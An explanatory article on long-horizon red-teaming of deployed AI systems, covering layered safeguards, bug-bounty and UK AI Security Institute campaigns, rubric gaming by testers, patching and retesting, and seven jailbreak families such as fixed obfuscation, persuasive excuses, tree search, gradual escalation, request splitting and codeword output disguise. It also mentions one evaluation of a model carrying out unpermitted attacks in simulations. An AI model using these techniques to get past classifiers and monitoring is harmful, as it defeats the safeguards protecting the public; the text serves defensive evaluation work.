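# Long-horizon red-teaming of deployed AI systems: which attacks succeed and how defences are judged

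## What is long-horizon red-teaming of a deployed AI system?

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find failures before real attackers do. According to Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, the practice began in the military and spread to cybersecurity, then to AI. NIST (2025), the US government's standards agency, defines AI red-teaming as structured testing, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse. Long-horizon red-teaming continues this testing for weeks or months against a system already in service, using people and programs that learn from each failed attempt.

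These failures are mostly failures of safeguards, the measures a developer adds to stop misuse. A large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) may be able to explain things its developer does not want it to explain to everyone, such as how to produce a dangerous pathogen. So the developer trains the model to refuse such requests, adds filters and monitors users' accounts. Red-teamers test these safeguards by trying to get the information despite them.

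### What the testers attack

People use "AI red-teaming" to describe attacks on different things. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the model, the product and the system. The model is a trained neural network. A product is an application that uses the model, such as an assistant for financial analysis. The system is the product together with its surroundings, including monitoring, engineering staff, users and anything else that interacts with it. A tester who types forbidden questions into a bare model learns about its training, but not whether a filter would have caught the answer or whether anyone would have noticed the two-hundredth attempt from the same account.

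In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's red team (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) warns that attacks on a model alone may not work on the finished product, and that testers who ignore the ordinary software around the model will miss security holes that an attacker could use. One of the team's operations found an attack that a list of forbidden questions would have missed. The testers first identified some internal functions, then got the system to write a script that ran them, and finally used the script to extract private user data.

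Even so, most red-teaming tests only the model. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking but, in generative AI, has narrowed to a search for model-level flaws. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes a similar point about biological safeguards, where current evaluations do not cover access controls or monitoring after release. When a company announces that it has red-teamed a new model, readers may want to ask which of these things it tested.

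### One request's way through the safeguards

A deliberately silly rule makes the machinery easier to follow. Imagine an assistant that must never reveal how a novel ends, run by a developer who guards endings as seriously as real developers guard information about pathogens. Its safeguards are the ones that Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, give to a hypothetical developer. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some limit.)

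A customer must prove her identity to open an account before she can ask anything. This check makes it hard for a banned user to sign up again, but it does not block any particular question. The customer then asks who the murderer is in a new crime novel. An input classifier, a separate automated system that sorts harmful requests from harmless ones, checks the question first. If the classifier flags it, the request is blocked and logged. Otherwise the question goes to the model, which has had refusal training and will probably decline. If the model does answer, an output classifier checks the question and answer together and can still block the reply. Any blocked reply is also logged.

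The safeguards described so far act within seconds on a single exchange. The developer also uses logs to respond more slowly to accounts that keep sending suspicious requests. It suspends the account, then warns the user, then bans her. In egregious cases, a person reviews the record and reports her to the authorities. To repair the other layers, the developer pays for reports of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past the safeguards, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. It also retrains the model and the classifiers every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found.

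Real systems use defences similar to this stack, though none matches it exactly. OpenAI lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and "offline detection and threat disruption" for Astra, the model it began releasing in September 2026. The last of these roughly corresponds to the slow part of the story above. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts such measures into three types. Access safeguards keep dangerous people out of the system, system safeguards stop those who get in from eliciting harmful behaviour, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as new attacks appear.

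The slow layers matter because many harmful projects need more than one answer. Wang and colleagues argue that where harm builds up over many turns, a developer can let some bad answers through and still prevent most of the damage if it finds and bans the users responsible in time. A test made up of single prompts never reaches these layers, so it cannot show whether they work.

### What time gives an attacker

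An attacker with only one attempt has to guess, but over a month she can learn something from every reply, including refusals. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes many successful prompting attacks as versions of a single loop, in which the attacker proposes some attempts, scores the responses, keeps the promising attempts and revises them for the next round. The loop can be run by a person, a search algorithm, or a second language model that gets a reward whenever an attack succeeds.

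Automation lets testers retry an attack many times with little effort. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) sets out the usual arrangement, in which an attacker model writes the prompts and a judge model grades the target's replies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a session at the UK AI Security Institute in which the system at first politely refused to give dangerous instructions. A test that stopped there would have recorded a success for the safeguards. The testers followed up with thousands of automated questions and prompts, and the system eventually gave the instructions.

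Attackers can also build on partial successes. The customer in the example may find that the assistant will discuss the mood of the final chapter, and she can start from there the next day. In Microsoft's data-theft operation, each step required the output of the previous one. A finished jailbreak can also be reused, both by its inventor and by others. Clymer and colleagues worry that people with no harmful plans of their own will find one and share it.

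Knowledge of the stack also helps, because an attacker who can tell whether a filter or the model refused a request knows which part of the attempt to rework. This advantage is inferred from how the safeguards are arranged, and nobody seems to have measured its size. Clymer and colleagues do have their testers told when they would have lost an account, but this is because real bans would keep interrupting the search for jailbreaks. The developer instead leaves the account open and adds the time the testers would have lost to a ban. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get around the identity checks.

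Time helps the defender too, because the developer can patch the system and ban users while the attacker revises. Wang and colleagues therefore want realistic tests of closed systems to assume a limited number of queries. An attack that needs unrestricted access and doesn't hide its purpose doesn't show what would happen in deployment. An extended campaign lets both sides learn during the test. Clymer and colleagues would start it before release and continue it for as long as the system is in use. Their testers may spend months searching for jailbreaks, and may look for them online or buy them, as a real attacker might.

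### Why a fixed list of prompts falls short

The simplest alternative to long-horizon red-teaming is to run a list of harmful prompts once before release and count the refusals. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes benchmarks as easily repeatable and usually automated, and red-team exercises as dynamic and interactive. A developer who wants to know whether this month's version refuses less often than last month's needs a repeatable test, such as a prompt list.

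A static attack is fixed in advance, like a list of fifty questions about fifty novels for the assistant that guards endings. An adaptive attack changes in response to the defence, as when a customer reads each refusal and words her next question accordingly. The two can give very different results for the same defence. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success near zero, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time with attacks tuned to each one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found the same kind of gap for AI agents, where some defences that did well against static attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones.

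These results show serious flaws in how researchers had been evaluating defences, but they are weaker evidence about deployed systems. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence in isolation, against an attacker who had ample computing power and no risk of losing an account. A full stack of defences might do much better, or its layers might all be weak against the same attacks, and only testing the whole stack can show which.

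A second problem with lists is that they contain only harms that someone has already thought of, and more computing power will not fix this. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that red-teaming is not benchmarking partly because, when a model gains a new ability such as greater skill at persuasion, testers may have to work out what could go wrong before anyone can write a question about it.

### Jailbreaks and levels of access

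In NIST's usage, a jailbreak comes from the system's own user, who is trying to get around restrictions on what the model may produce. Prompt injection usually comes from an outsider, who hides instructions in an email or web page that the assistant reads on the user's behalf. The assistant then follows those instructions, and the user is generally the victim.

A jailbreak is narrow if it only reveals the murderer in one particular novel, and universal if the same trick gets the customer the ending of almost any book in the shop. The distinction matters because a harmful project usually involves many questions. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the leader of the UK AI Security Institute's red team, contrasts a one-off toxic reply with a method for repeatedly getting harmful and accurate information.

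There is no agreed threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal". Clymer and colleagues set a strict one, requiring a procedure, automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into one the model will answer as fully as if it had no safeguards. Other teams accept a technique that works on most questions in a fixed list. Two companies can therefore both report that testers found no universal jailbreak and mean rather different things.

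Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. A black-box attacker sees only the system's output, while a white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, the numbers set by training. Nasr and colleagues further distinguish black-box attackers who see only finished text from those who also see the probabilities the model gives to possible words, which provide much richer feedback. An ordinary user of a commercial chatbot sees only finished text. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the mathematically sophisticated attacks common in the research literature typically need full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not give. In their experience, simple techniques often work just as well.

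The word "adaptive" is used in two ways. NIST uses it for an attacker who has explicit knowledge of the defences from the start, whereas the 2026 study of AI agents uses it for an attacker who starts with only black-box access and revises the attack based on the system's responses. Over a long campaign, the second kind of attacker tends to learn the defences too.

### Whose attack the test stands for

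Every red-team exercise imitates somebody, whether or not the testers say who. Microsoft's team calls this person the "Actor", who may be a scammer or an ordinary user who stumbles on a failure without meaning any harm. Clymer and colleagues build their example around a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend, who puts more than two weeks into an attempt. Nasr and colleagues assume a much stronger attacker, who knows how the defence works and has large computing resources. They chose that attacker because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken at all, not how hard it is to break. By their standard, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of GPUs (the chips that run AI models) is not secure. A novice could perhaps afford that computing time but might not know how to use it.

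So a result for one attacker does not automatically transfer to the next, and amateurs may succeed even where paid experts fail. Clymer and colleagues still rely on a version of the inference that if experts fail, amateurs will too, and they ask for testers who are more competent on average than individual novices and well paid for success. But they also note that testers cannot break the law to get new accounts, as a criminal might, so expert judgement has to fill in for the methods testers are not allowed to try. They add that after release the defence faces a whole population, in which one unusually lucky or gifted person can publish what a small team missed.

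A difference in expert effort between two models may not hold for other attackers. Davies's team needed about ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models also released six months apart. The ten-minute attack, however, was a public one that the team already knew about. A novice who had come across it might have been nearly as quick as the experts on the older model but might fail entirely on the newer one. The increase in difficulty could therefore be far more than 40-fold for that novice, and less than 40-fold for a funded team with better tools than the Institute's.

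The target needs to be defined as precisely as the attacker. On a single model, Davies's team took about five hours to get answers to a narrow class of biological requests that the developer had worked hard to block, and about ten minutes to get other harmful material. The AI Security Institute asks developers to state which threat actors their safeguards are meant to stop and what they assume about those actors. GovAI would also have developers report separately on each major way they offer the model, because its safeguards may differ between platforms or classes of customer.

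## How is an extended campaign run, and what have repeated rounds found?

The significance of a claim that testers spent 3,000 hours on a system without finding a universal jailbreak depends on who the testers were, what they had to extract and how success was judged. Developers usually publish few of these details. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives one of the fuller accounts, describing a paid campaign against a prototype safeguard.

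The prototype put an input classifier and an output classifier around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The output classifier could cut off an answer partway through. To train the classifiers, Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which it calls a constitution, and had a language model generate examples of both.

### Recruiting testers and setting the task

Anthropic recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 based on their free time, red-teaming experience and signs of ethical judgement. The group included academics, professional testers and keen newcomers. Sharma and colleagues estimate that only 183 of them were active, defined as sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times.

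It makes sense to screen out anyone who might use paid testing to practise for a poisoning, but they are also the people the safeguard is meant to stop. Sharma and colleagues accept that their testers represent only some possible adversaries.

Anthropic gave every tester the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, chosen so that the questions themselves would not spread dangerous information. A report could earn up to $15,000, and the amount grew with the number of questions answered. This encouraged testers to look for universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that worked on only one question would earn little. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

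The testers also had help from Anthropic, which explained the system's architecture to them and, for most of the programme, told them which answers had passed and let them submit once more. An amateur attacking the real product would get no such feedback and might be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

### Marking the answers

Anthropic compared each answer with what a helpful-only model would give, which is a version of the model trained to be useful but not to refuse. Counting refusals isn't enough, because a system can answer a dangerous question too vaguely to be useful.

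For the assistant that must never reveal how a novel ends, the marker would first ask an unguarded copy for the ending several times and make a rubric of the recurring points, such as the murderer's name, the motive and the clue that gave her away. The marker would then count how many of these points appear in the answer that a tester extracted, and divide that number by the unguarded copy's average score. Anthropic had language models write and apply the rubrics. An answer passed, and counted towards payment, if it reached half of the unguarded score.

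The weakness of this method is that an answer can score points on the rubric without helping anyone, as the testers found out fairly quickly. In the highest-scoring reports, Sharma and colleagues saw two main strategies. Some testers reworded the question until it was nearly harmless but its answer still overlapped with the rubric. Others asked for enormously long answers, which scored points through sheer volume. A customer of the novel assistant might likewise ask for a very long essay on motives in crime fiction and score a few points without learning who committed the crime.

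Sharma and colleagues conclude that the marking was the weakest part of the set-up, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. Besides reading the transcripts, they ran a random tenth of the campaign's prompts on a helpful-only model with no safeguards, and only about 16% produced a passing answer. They attribute this low figure to testers having changed what the questions meant.

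This is partly good news for the classifiers, since some of the apparent breaches were hardly breaches. But testers spent time gaming the rubric that they could have spent trying to break the safeguard. They were also paid once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to build stronger attacks, as Sharma and colleagues admit.

### What the campaign found

The testers submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, even at the half-detail threshold, though nine answered more than six. At a stricter threshold, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. The most successful tester answered six across all their reports combined.

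More than 30 reports reached the half-detail mark on the easiest question, but only four did on the hardest. A set of ten questions might therefore have produced a universal jailbreak if all were as easy as the easiest, or made the system look almost perfect if all were as hard as the hardest. Sharma and colleagues advise developers to pick questions that a malicious person would need answered.

One report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak turned out to result from a programming error, which let up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) through after the output classifier had flagged the answer as harmful. Sharma and colleagues reasonably leave this out of the classifiers' record, because the classifiers had worked correctly. But a real attacker would still have received the text, so anyone judging the deployed system should count it as a failure, one that testing the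 classifiers alone would have missed.

The prototype was also far too strict to sell. It would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic later built a version that raised refusals there by only 0.38 percentage points. The paper's summary gives this figure a few lines below the 3,000 hours of testing, but the testers attacked the strict prototype, not the later version. The evidence for the later version comes from automated tests on chemical-weapons questions.

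Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate how much partial success helps an attacker. They model a harmful project as a chain of steps and assume, based on their best tester, that the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a project is about 0.6%. They rightly call the model illustrative. It treats all steps as equally hard, although their own results varied between questions, and it ignores that an attacker who fails at one step can try again the next day.

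### How many hours, and in which exercise?

Anthropic estimated the testers' hours from its usage logs. It divided the logs into blocks of time, counted every block in which a tester had used the system, and calibrated the totals against surveys. It paid $50 per survey regardless of the hours reported. The mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so "over 3,000 hours" is a cautious figure. Even this may be too high if testers overstated how long they worked.

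The mean estimate works out to about 26 hours for each of the 183 active testers. Many people working for a few days each may not find the same things as a small team that spends months learning one system.

This bounty was separate from the public demonstration that Anthropic put online in February 2025. People often confuse the two, probably because their estimated hours were similar. The demonstration was open to anyone, and some participants cleared every level, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours is therefore true only of the bounty, not of Anthropic's classifiers in general.

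### The UK AI Security Institute's record

The Institute's testers work differently from a bounty crowd. They are a small team of specialists who go back to the same companies with each new model, and the usual measure of their work is the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak. Davies's talk of December 2025 gives the earlier times. For 2026 there are two models from OpenAI: GPT-5.5, on which the news site The Decoder reported the Institute's findings, and GPT-5.6, for which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a short account of the Institute's testing. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.)

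| What the Institute attacked | Time to a jailbreak | Account |
|---|---|---|
| An unnamed model | About 10 minutes, with a public attack | Davies |
| Another model, released six months later | Over 7 hours | Davies |
| One model, biological misuse | About 5 hours | Davies |
| The same model, other harms | About 10 minutes | Davies |
| Recent models from different companies | From about 30 minutes to about 5 hours | Davies |
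| GPT-5.5, cyber misuse | 6 hours | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6, cyber misuse, several rounds | Often within hours, with a success in every round | OpenAI |

The most important fact in this record is that, as of that talk, the Institute had broken every model it had tried. The 2026 results fit that pattern. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including ones where the model works through many steps on its own. On GPT-5.6, the Institute's jailbreaks let the model work for long stretches on finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability). They also seemed to leave the model as capable as before on public tests of hacking skill, which is serious because a jailbreak that badly weakens the model is of little use to an attacker.

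The times support a contrast between minutes and hours, but they don't form a neat trend. The six hours for GPT-5.5 and the seven hours for the unnamed model come from different systems and perhaps from different kinds of request, so they shouldn't be read as a slight decline. Davies attributes the better results to companies spending money on particular safeguards, such as separate classifiers, and sees little sign that smarter models resist attack better by themselves. In a competition that the Institute ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, a model's score on a difficult science exam explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted. Davies's explanation also fits the gap between five hours and ten minutes on a single model, where the intelligence is the same and only the effort put into blocking differs.

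Davies adds that his team's attacks have grown more sophisticated as the defences improved. If so, both attacks and defences may be improving even if the time stays at six hours for a year.

### What makes the clock run faster or slower

The Institute's testers see things that a customer can't. On GPT-5.6 they could see the reasoning of the system that judges whether an answer is harmful, the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and each classifier's label as they worked. Anthropic has given government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, and says this let them refine their attacks. A customer learns only that the assistant blocked her question, but a tester with the scores might learn that one wording came much closer to passing than another, and would know which to keep.

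Exemption from account bans probably matters too. OpenAI said that it selectively disabled "certain mitigations and enforcement" for testers in its 2025 work with the Institute on biological safeguards. A member of the public who had hundreds of requests blocked in an afternoon would have a good chance of losing their account.

It is difficult to say how much longer bans would make a real attack. Six hours of testing might become a day or two if new accounts are cheap and quick to get, but the attacker might give up if each one needs a fresh identity document. No report of the Institute's work adds the time lost to bans, as Clymer and colleagues would, so the Institute's times are best read as the effort needed to find a jailbreak when there is no enforcement.

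Skill has the same effect, because experienced red-teamers start with knowledge that a novice lacks. Davies's team had been doing this work for two years when he spoke. OpenAI prefers to rehire the same private red-teaming companies because they already know its policies and models, and Anthropic says that long collaborations uncover more complex flaws than single evaluations do.

Prior knowledge can reduce the time anyone needs to break a system. The ten-minute result, for example, measures only how long it took to apply a known attack. If someone spent six hours finding a jailbreak and posted it online, then until the developer fixed it, others could copy it in a few minutes. How quickly the developer fixes a jailbreak can therefore matter as much as how hard it was to find.

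### Campaigns that found no universal jailbreak

Several company campaigns in 2026 ended better for the defenders. Anthropic ran a public bug bounty for Claude Fable 5 that drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to the trade publication SC Media. Participants found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on specific tasks. The average of about 100 attempts an hour suggests that much of the attacking was automated.

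Contracted testers tested its successor, Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports their results. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker on 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful information on two, both borderline.

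In the Trajectory Labs exercise, testers reported 11 possible breaks, but after reading the transcripts Anthropic accepted none as a universal jailbreak. In one, the model had found and patched a vulnerability, which the rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into pieces that were each permitted. Six of these produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only after a weaker AI model had supplied the critical parts.

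Whether those four count as failures depends on what the safeguard is for. A working exploit is just as useful to an attacker if two models helped to write it. Anthropic responds that it expects weaker models to produce comparable results without Fable 5.1's help, in which case that help made no important difference. The argument is sensible, but it rests on an expectation, and a test in which the weaker model worked alone would make it more convincing.

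OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria, even though they could see which part of the safeguards had blocked them. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get the model to do something forbidden while leaving it able to do the task well, so testers may have found weaker jailbreaks that didn't qualify.

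These results are encouraging, but they include no testing by the Institute (AISI), which has the strongest record of the testers. Four private organisations also tested GPT-5.6, for more than a month, and OpenAI fixed everything they found before launch, yet the Institute still broke that system in every round. OpenAI describes no comparable jailbreak round by the Institute on Astra. The Institute did publish an evaluation of Astra in September 2026, but it covered attacks that the model carried out without permission in simulations, not attempts to jailbreak it. Until the Institute has tried to jailbreak Astra, the clean result is weaker evidence than it looks.

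### Fixing a jailbreak and testing again

A report is only useful to the developer if someone can repeat the attack. OpenAI therefore asks its private testers for the full record of each attempt, reproduces the jailbreak, changes the safeguards and tries the jailbreak again. Security researchers have long had customs for reporting software bugs, and in 2025 the Institute worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how far these apply to AI safeguards.

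Bug bounties carry over imperfectly from software to AI systems because the repair is different. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can often just correct it, as with the 128-token error in Anthropic's bounty. A jailbreak that fools a classifier has no faulty line to correct, so the developer has to train the classifier to recognise the trick. In the method of Sharma and colleagues, the developer describes known techniques to a language model, has it write new attacks in the same style and trains the classifiers on them. A single report can then protect against many similar attacks, at least if the generated attacks resemble those that attackers later try.

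Rapid response means doing this while the system is in service, without waiting for the next model. It aims to shorten the time in which people can copy a jailbreak. Anthropic lists it with the bug bounty among the protections for its more dangerous models, and OpenAI has a team for rapid response. Speed helps most against attacks that spread in public, since a developer can't patch a jailbreak its finder keeps secret unless monitoring catches it.

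OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 show the effect of one repair unusually clearly. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which would take a single A100 chip about 80 years. It then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attacker could initially solve 10.0% of the tasks, which fell to zero after further changes.

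The zero applies only to that attack on those tasks. OpenAI also reproduced and mitigated the jailbreaks that the Institute had reported by launch, but the Institute still expected more testing to find similar ones. If a hundred wordings exploit the same weakness and a patch covers only the ten that testers reported, the patch will pass every retest of those ten while the other ninety still work.

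The tests on Astra separate these possibilities better than most. OpenAI first repeated old cyber jailbreaks, and none produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a set of exploit-writing tasks. Systematic variations of established attacks also failed. OpenAI then searched for new techniques, found more jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and patched them. If it had stopped before that search, it could have reported that no attack succeeded.

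Retesting with old attacks also tends to exaggerate the newer model's improvement. On one fixed set of cyber prompts, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59.0%. For one group of biological requests, the figures were 97.3% and 5.8%. But automated attackers had written these prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly, as OpenAI acknowledges. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training. That makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise one attacker's style, but it does not show how well Astra would resist attacks developed against it.

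Anthropic's automated test keeps changing, so a newer model may score better because the test got easier rather than because its safeguards improved. In the test, an AI attacker gets 400 calls to the target, learns when the safeguards block it, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Between models, Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven and made the grading stricter. It then reran the older models on the new version to allow a fair comparison, and Fable 5.1 came out about as robust as Fable 5.

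A retest should also include harmless requests. A patch that blocks every question about chemistry will pass any test made of old chemical-weapons jailbreaks, but it will also block legitimate questions from students and pharmacists. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and admits that they hinder some legitimate users.

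Finally, the version that people will use has to be tested. After the Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but The Decoder reported that the Institute could not verify how well the final configuration worked. The six-hour figure describes the system before those updates, and there is no independent figure for the system after them.

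## Which attack families still succeed within one conversation?

Grouping jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit helps a developer who has patched ten wordings of one attack anticipate what else might work. In *SoK*, a survey of the research literature, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 116 distinct jailbreak attacks. Those that take place within a single conversation fall roughly into seven families, and some still work much better than others. On the best-defended models, standard ways of disguising a request now almost never work by themselves. Attacks that are adjusted after each refusal still succeed on several per cent of requests. Ordinary persuasion barely works on one recent model but works quite often on its successor.

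### Seven families

Fixed obfuscation hides the request in a form chosen in advance, such as a cipher or a stock role-play template. In the example of the assistant that must never reveal how a novel ends, the customer might ask in Morse code for the murderer's name. She doesn't use feedback from the assistant's replies, so the attack takes almost no effort to repeat. The disguise makes the question harder for the input classifier to recognise. It also makes refusal training less reliable, because that training may have included few coded requests.

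In one-shot persuasion, the attacker asks the question in readable text and gives a reason to answer it. The customer might claim to be a librarian who has to warn grieving readers about the last chapter. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes appeals to authority, emotion, urgency and past cooperation, and cites an earlier catalogue of forty such techniques. This family uses no feedback either. It mainly challenges refusal training, because a real librarian might send the same message and a filter for suspicious wording would find little to flag.

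Iterative rewriting starts with a prompt of this kind and uses a second language model to revise it after each refusal. Tree search revises several versions at once and continues with only the promising ones. Both methods use the target's replies as feedback and need more queries than persuasion, although the prompt that works can fit in a single message. They exploit weaknesses in refusal training by searching for requests that the model refuses inconsistently. They also produce a series of refused requests that account monitoring could detect.

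Gradual escalation spreads the request over several turns. The customer asks about the book's themes, then about its most surprising chapter, then about which character had the best motive. Each answer helps her choose the next question and makes that question seem more natural. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that many safety mechanisms are most reliable when the harmful intent is explicit in a single turn. Escalation therefore makes both the model's own training and any classifier that reads messages one at a time less reliable.

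*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two more weaknesses that Anthropic's testers found in its earlier classifiers. An attacker can split a request into pieces, scatter them through a long harmless document and have the model reassemble them. The input classifier has trouble detecting the request because each piece looks harmless. An attacker can also have the model disguise its output, for example by replacing sensitive words with innocent ones, such as "baked", whose intended meaning the attacker knows. This makes harmful output harder for the output classifier to detect, especially if it has no access to the question. Once designed, neither attack needs feedback, and attackers can combine the two.

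Most real jailbreaks combine these techniques. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the testing organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some carry the harmful request, some disguise the text, and others make the model more willing to answer. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, even with at most one disguise in each. A family name therefore describes what an attack mainly relies on, but seldom everything in it.

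### Three models, four families

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026, Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence) compared four of these families on three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It used 7,826 harmful requests in ten broad categories, including hate speech, copyright, cybersecurity and child safety. An uncensored AI model ran the attacks without a human expert and saw only each target's text replies. An attempt counted as a success if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

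| Family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative rewriting (partial) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The rows count attempts differently. An attempt at tree search is a whole search on one request, whereas the obfuscation row counts each of six disguises separately. This makes little difference, because disguises succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8. Even if each success had come from a different request, they would have worked on only about 1% of the 7,826 requests. One of the six disguises split the request into pieces, so the result also suggests that the simplest kind of splitting no longer works well.

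The iterative-rewriting figures are weaker evidence because that campaign covered only 38 of the 55 harm subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, where a software fault stopped it midway. Franco abandoned the campaign on Fable 5.1 because of the cost. The study did not test gradual escalation, so its totals exclude an attack family that other researchers have found effective.

### Why the newest model did worst

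Franco ran only two attack families, tree search and persuasion, in full against all three models. Across the two, Fable 5.1 gave 856 more harmful answers than Fable 5, and about two-thirds of the difference came from persuasion.

Part of the remaining difference comes from how often the models answered. Opus 4.8 returned some text on 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5 on 56.1% and Fable 5.1 on 76.4%. When the models did answer, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Much of Fable 5's lead under tree search therefore came from attempts where it returned no text. Missing answers explain much less of the difference under persuasion, which succeeded on 3.1% of answered attempts for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1.

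The rates in the table are closer to what an attacker would experience, because an attacker who gets no answer from a deployed system has failed. The empty reply may even come from a filter that is working as intended. Leaving out unanswered attempts makes sense for comparing how the models handle requests they respond to. The table doesn't show whether Fable 5 also gives no answer to harmless requests, which would make its lead less impressive.

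The immediate reason for Fable 5.1's poor result is that it accepts excuses more readily. It did worst in subcategories where a respectable excuse is easy to invent. Attacks succeeded in 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation, 31.7% of those involving white-collar crime and 27.6% of those involving violence or gore. A fraudster can pose as a compliance officer, and many novelists have good reasons to ask about violence. We can't tell from Franco's data what changed in the model's training. Anthropic may have made the model more willing to help people with legitimate reasons, and therefore also people who invent them, but this is a guess.

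Franco also changed the attacker, testing Fable 5.1 some months after the other models and using a newer AI model that might have been better at writing attacks. Franco replies that a stronger attacker should do better with every method, whereas success against the Fable models rose about eighteenfold under persuasion and less than twofold under tree search. This argument is not decisive, because a better writer could help persuasion more. One-shot persuasion depends entirely on how well the first message is written, while tree search gives a poor writer more chances. Franco's stronger argument is that tree search on child-safety requests succeeded about half as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, and a better attacker would not make a model safer. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the difference came from the attacker, but Franco has not done this.

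The ranking also depends on the mix of harms. Subcategories contain between 28 and 599 requests, and many concern topics such as insults or financial advice, unlike the weapons questions in Anthropic's bug bounty. On cybersecurity alone, the combined success rate was 9.24% for Opus 4.8, 1.17% for Fable 5.1 and 0.28% for Fable 5, so a company worried about hacking would rank Opus 4.8 well below the other two. Anthropic's own automated test found the two Fable models about equally robust. This does not necessarily conflict with Franco's result, because Anthropic used different tasks and a different attacker.

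### Why most successes came early

Under tree search, slightly more than half of the successes against each Fable model came at the first step. Iterative rewriting could run for 12 rounds, but its successes against Opus 4.8 were concentrated in the first two. Franco suggests that when a small change of framing is enough to make the model comply, the attacker finds it quickly, and that further rewriting does little against the refusals that remain.

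Two features of the test exaggerate this pattern. Requests drop out once an attack succeeds, so the ones left for later rounds are harder. The search tree was also only three steps deep, so no success could come after the third step. *PsychJail* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an automated persuader that had up to five turns, with the median success coming on the first turn. But its training rewarded early success, which discouraged slower attacks.

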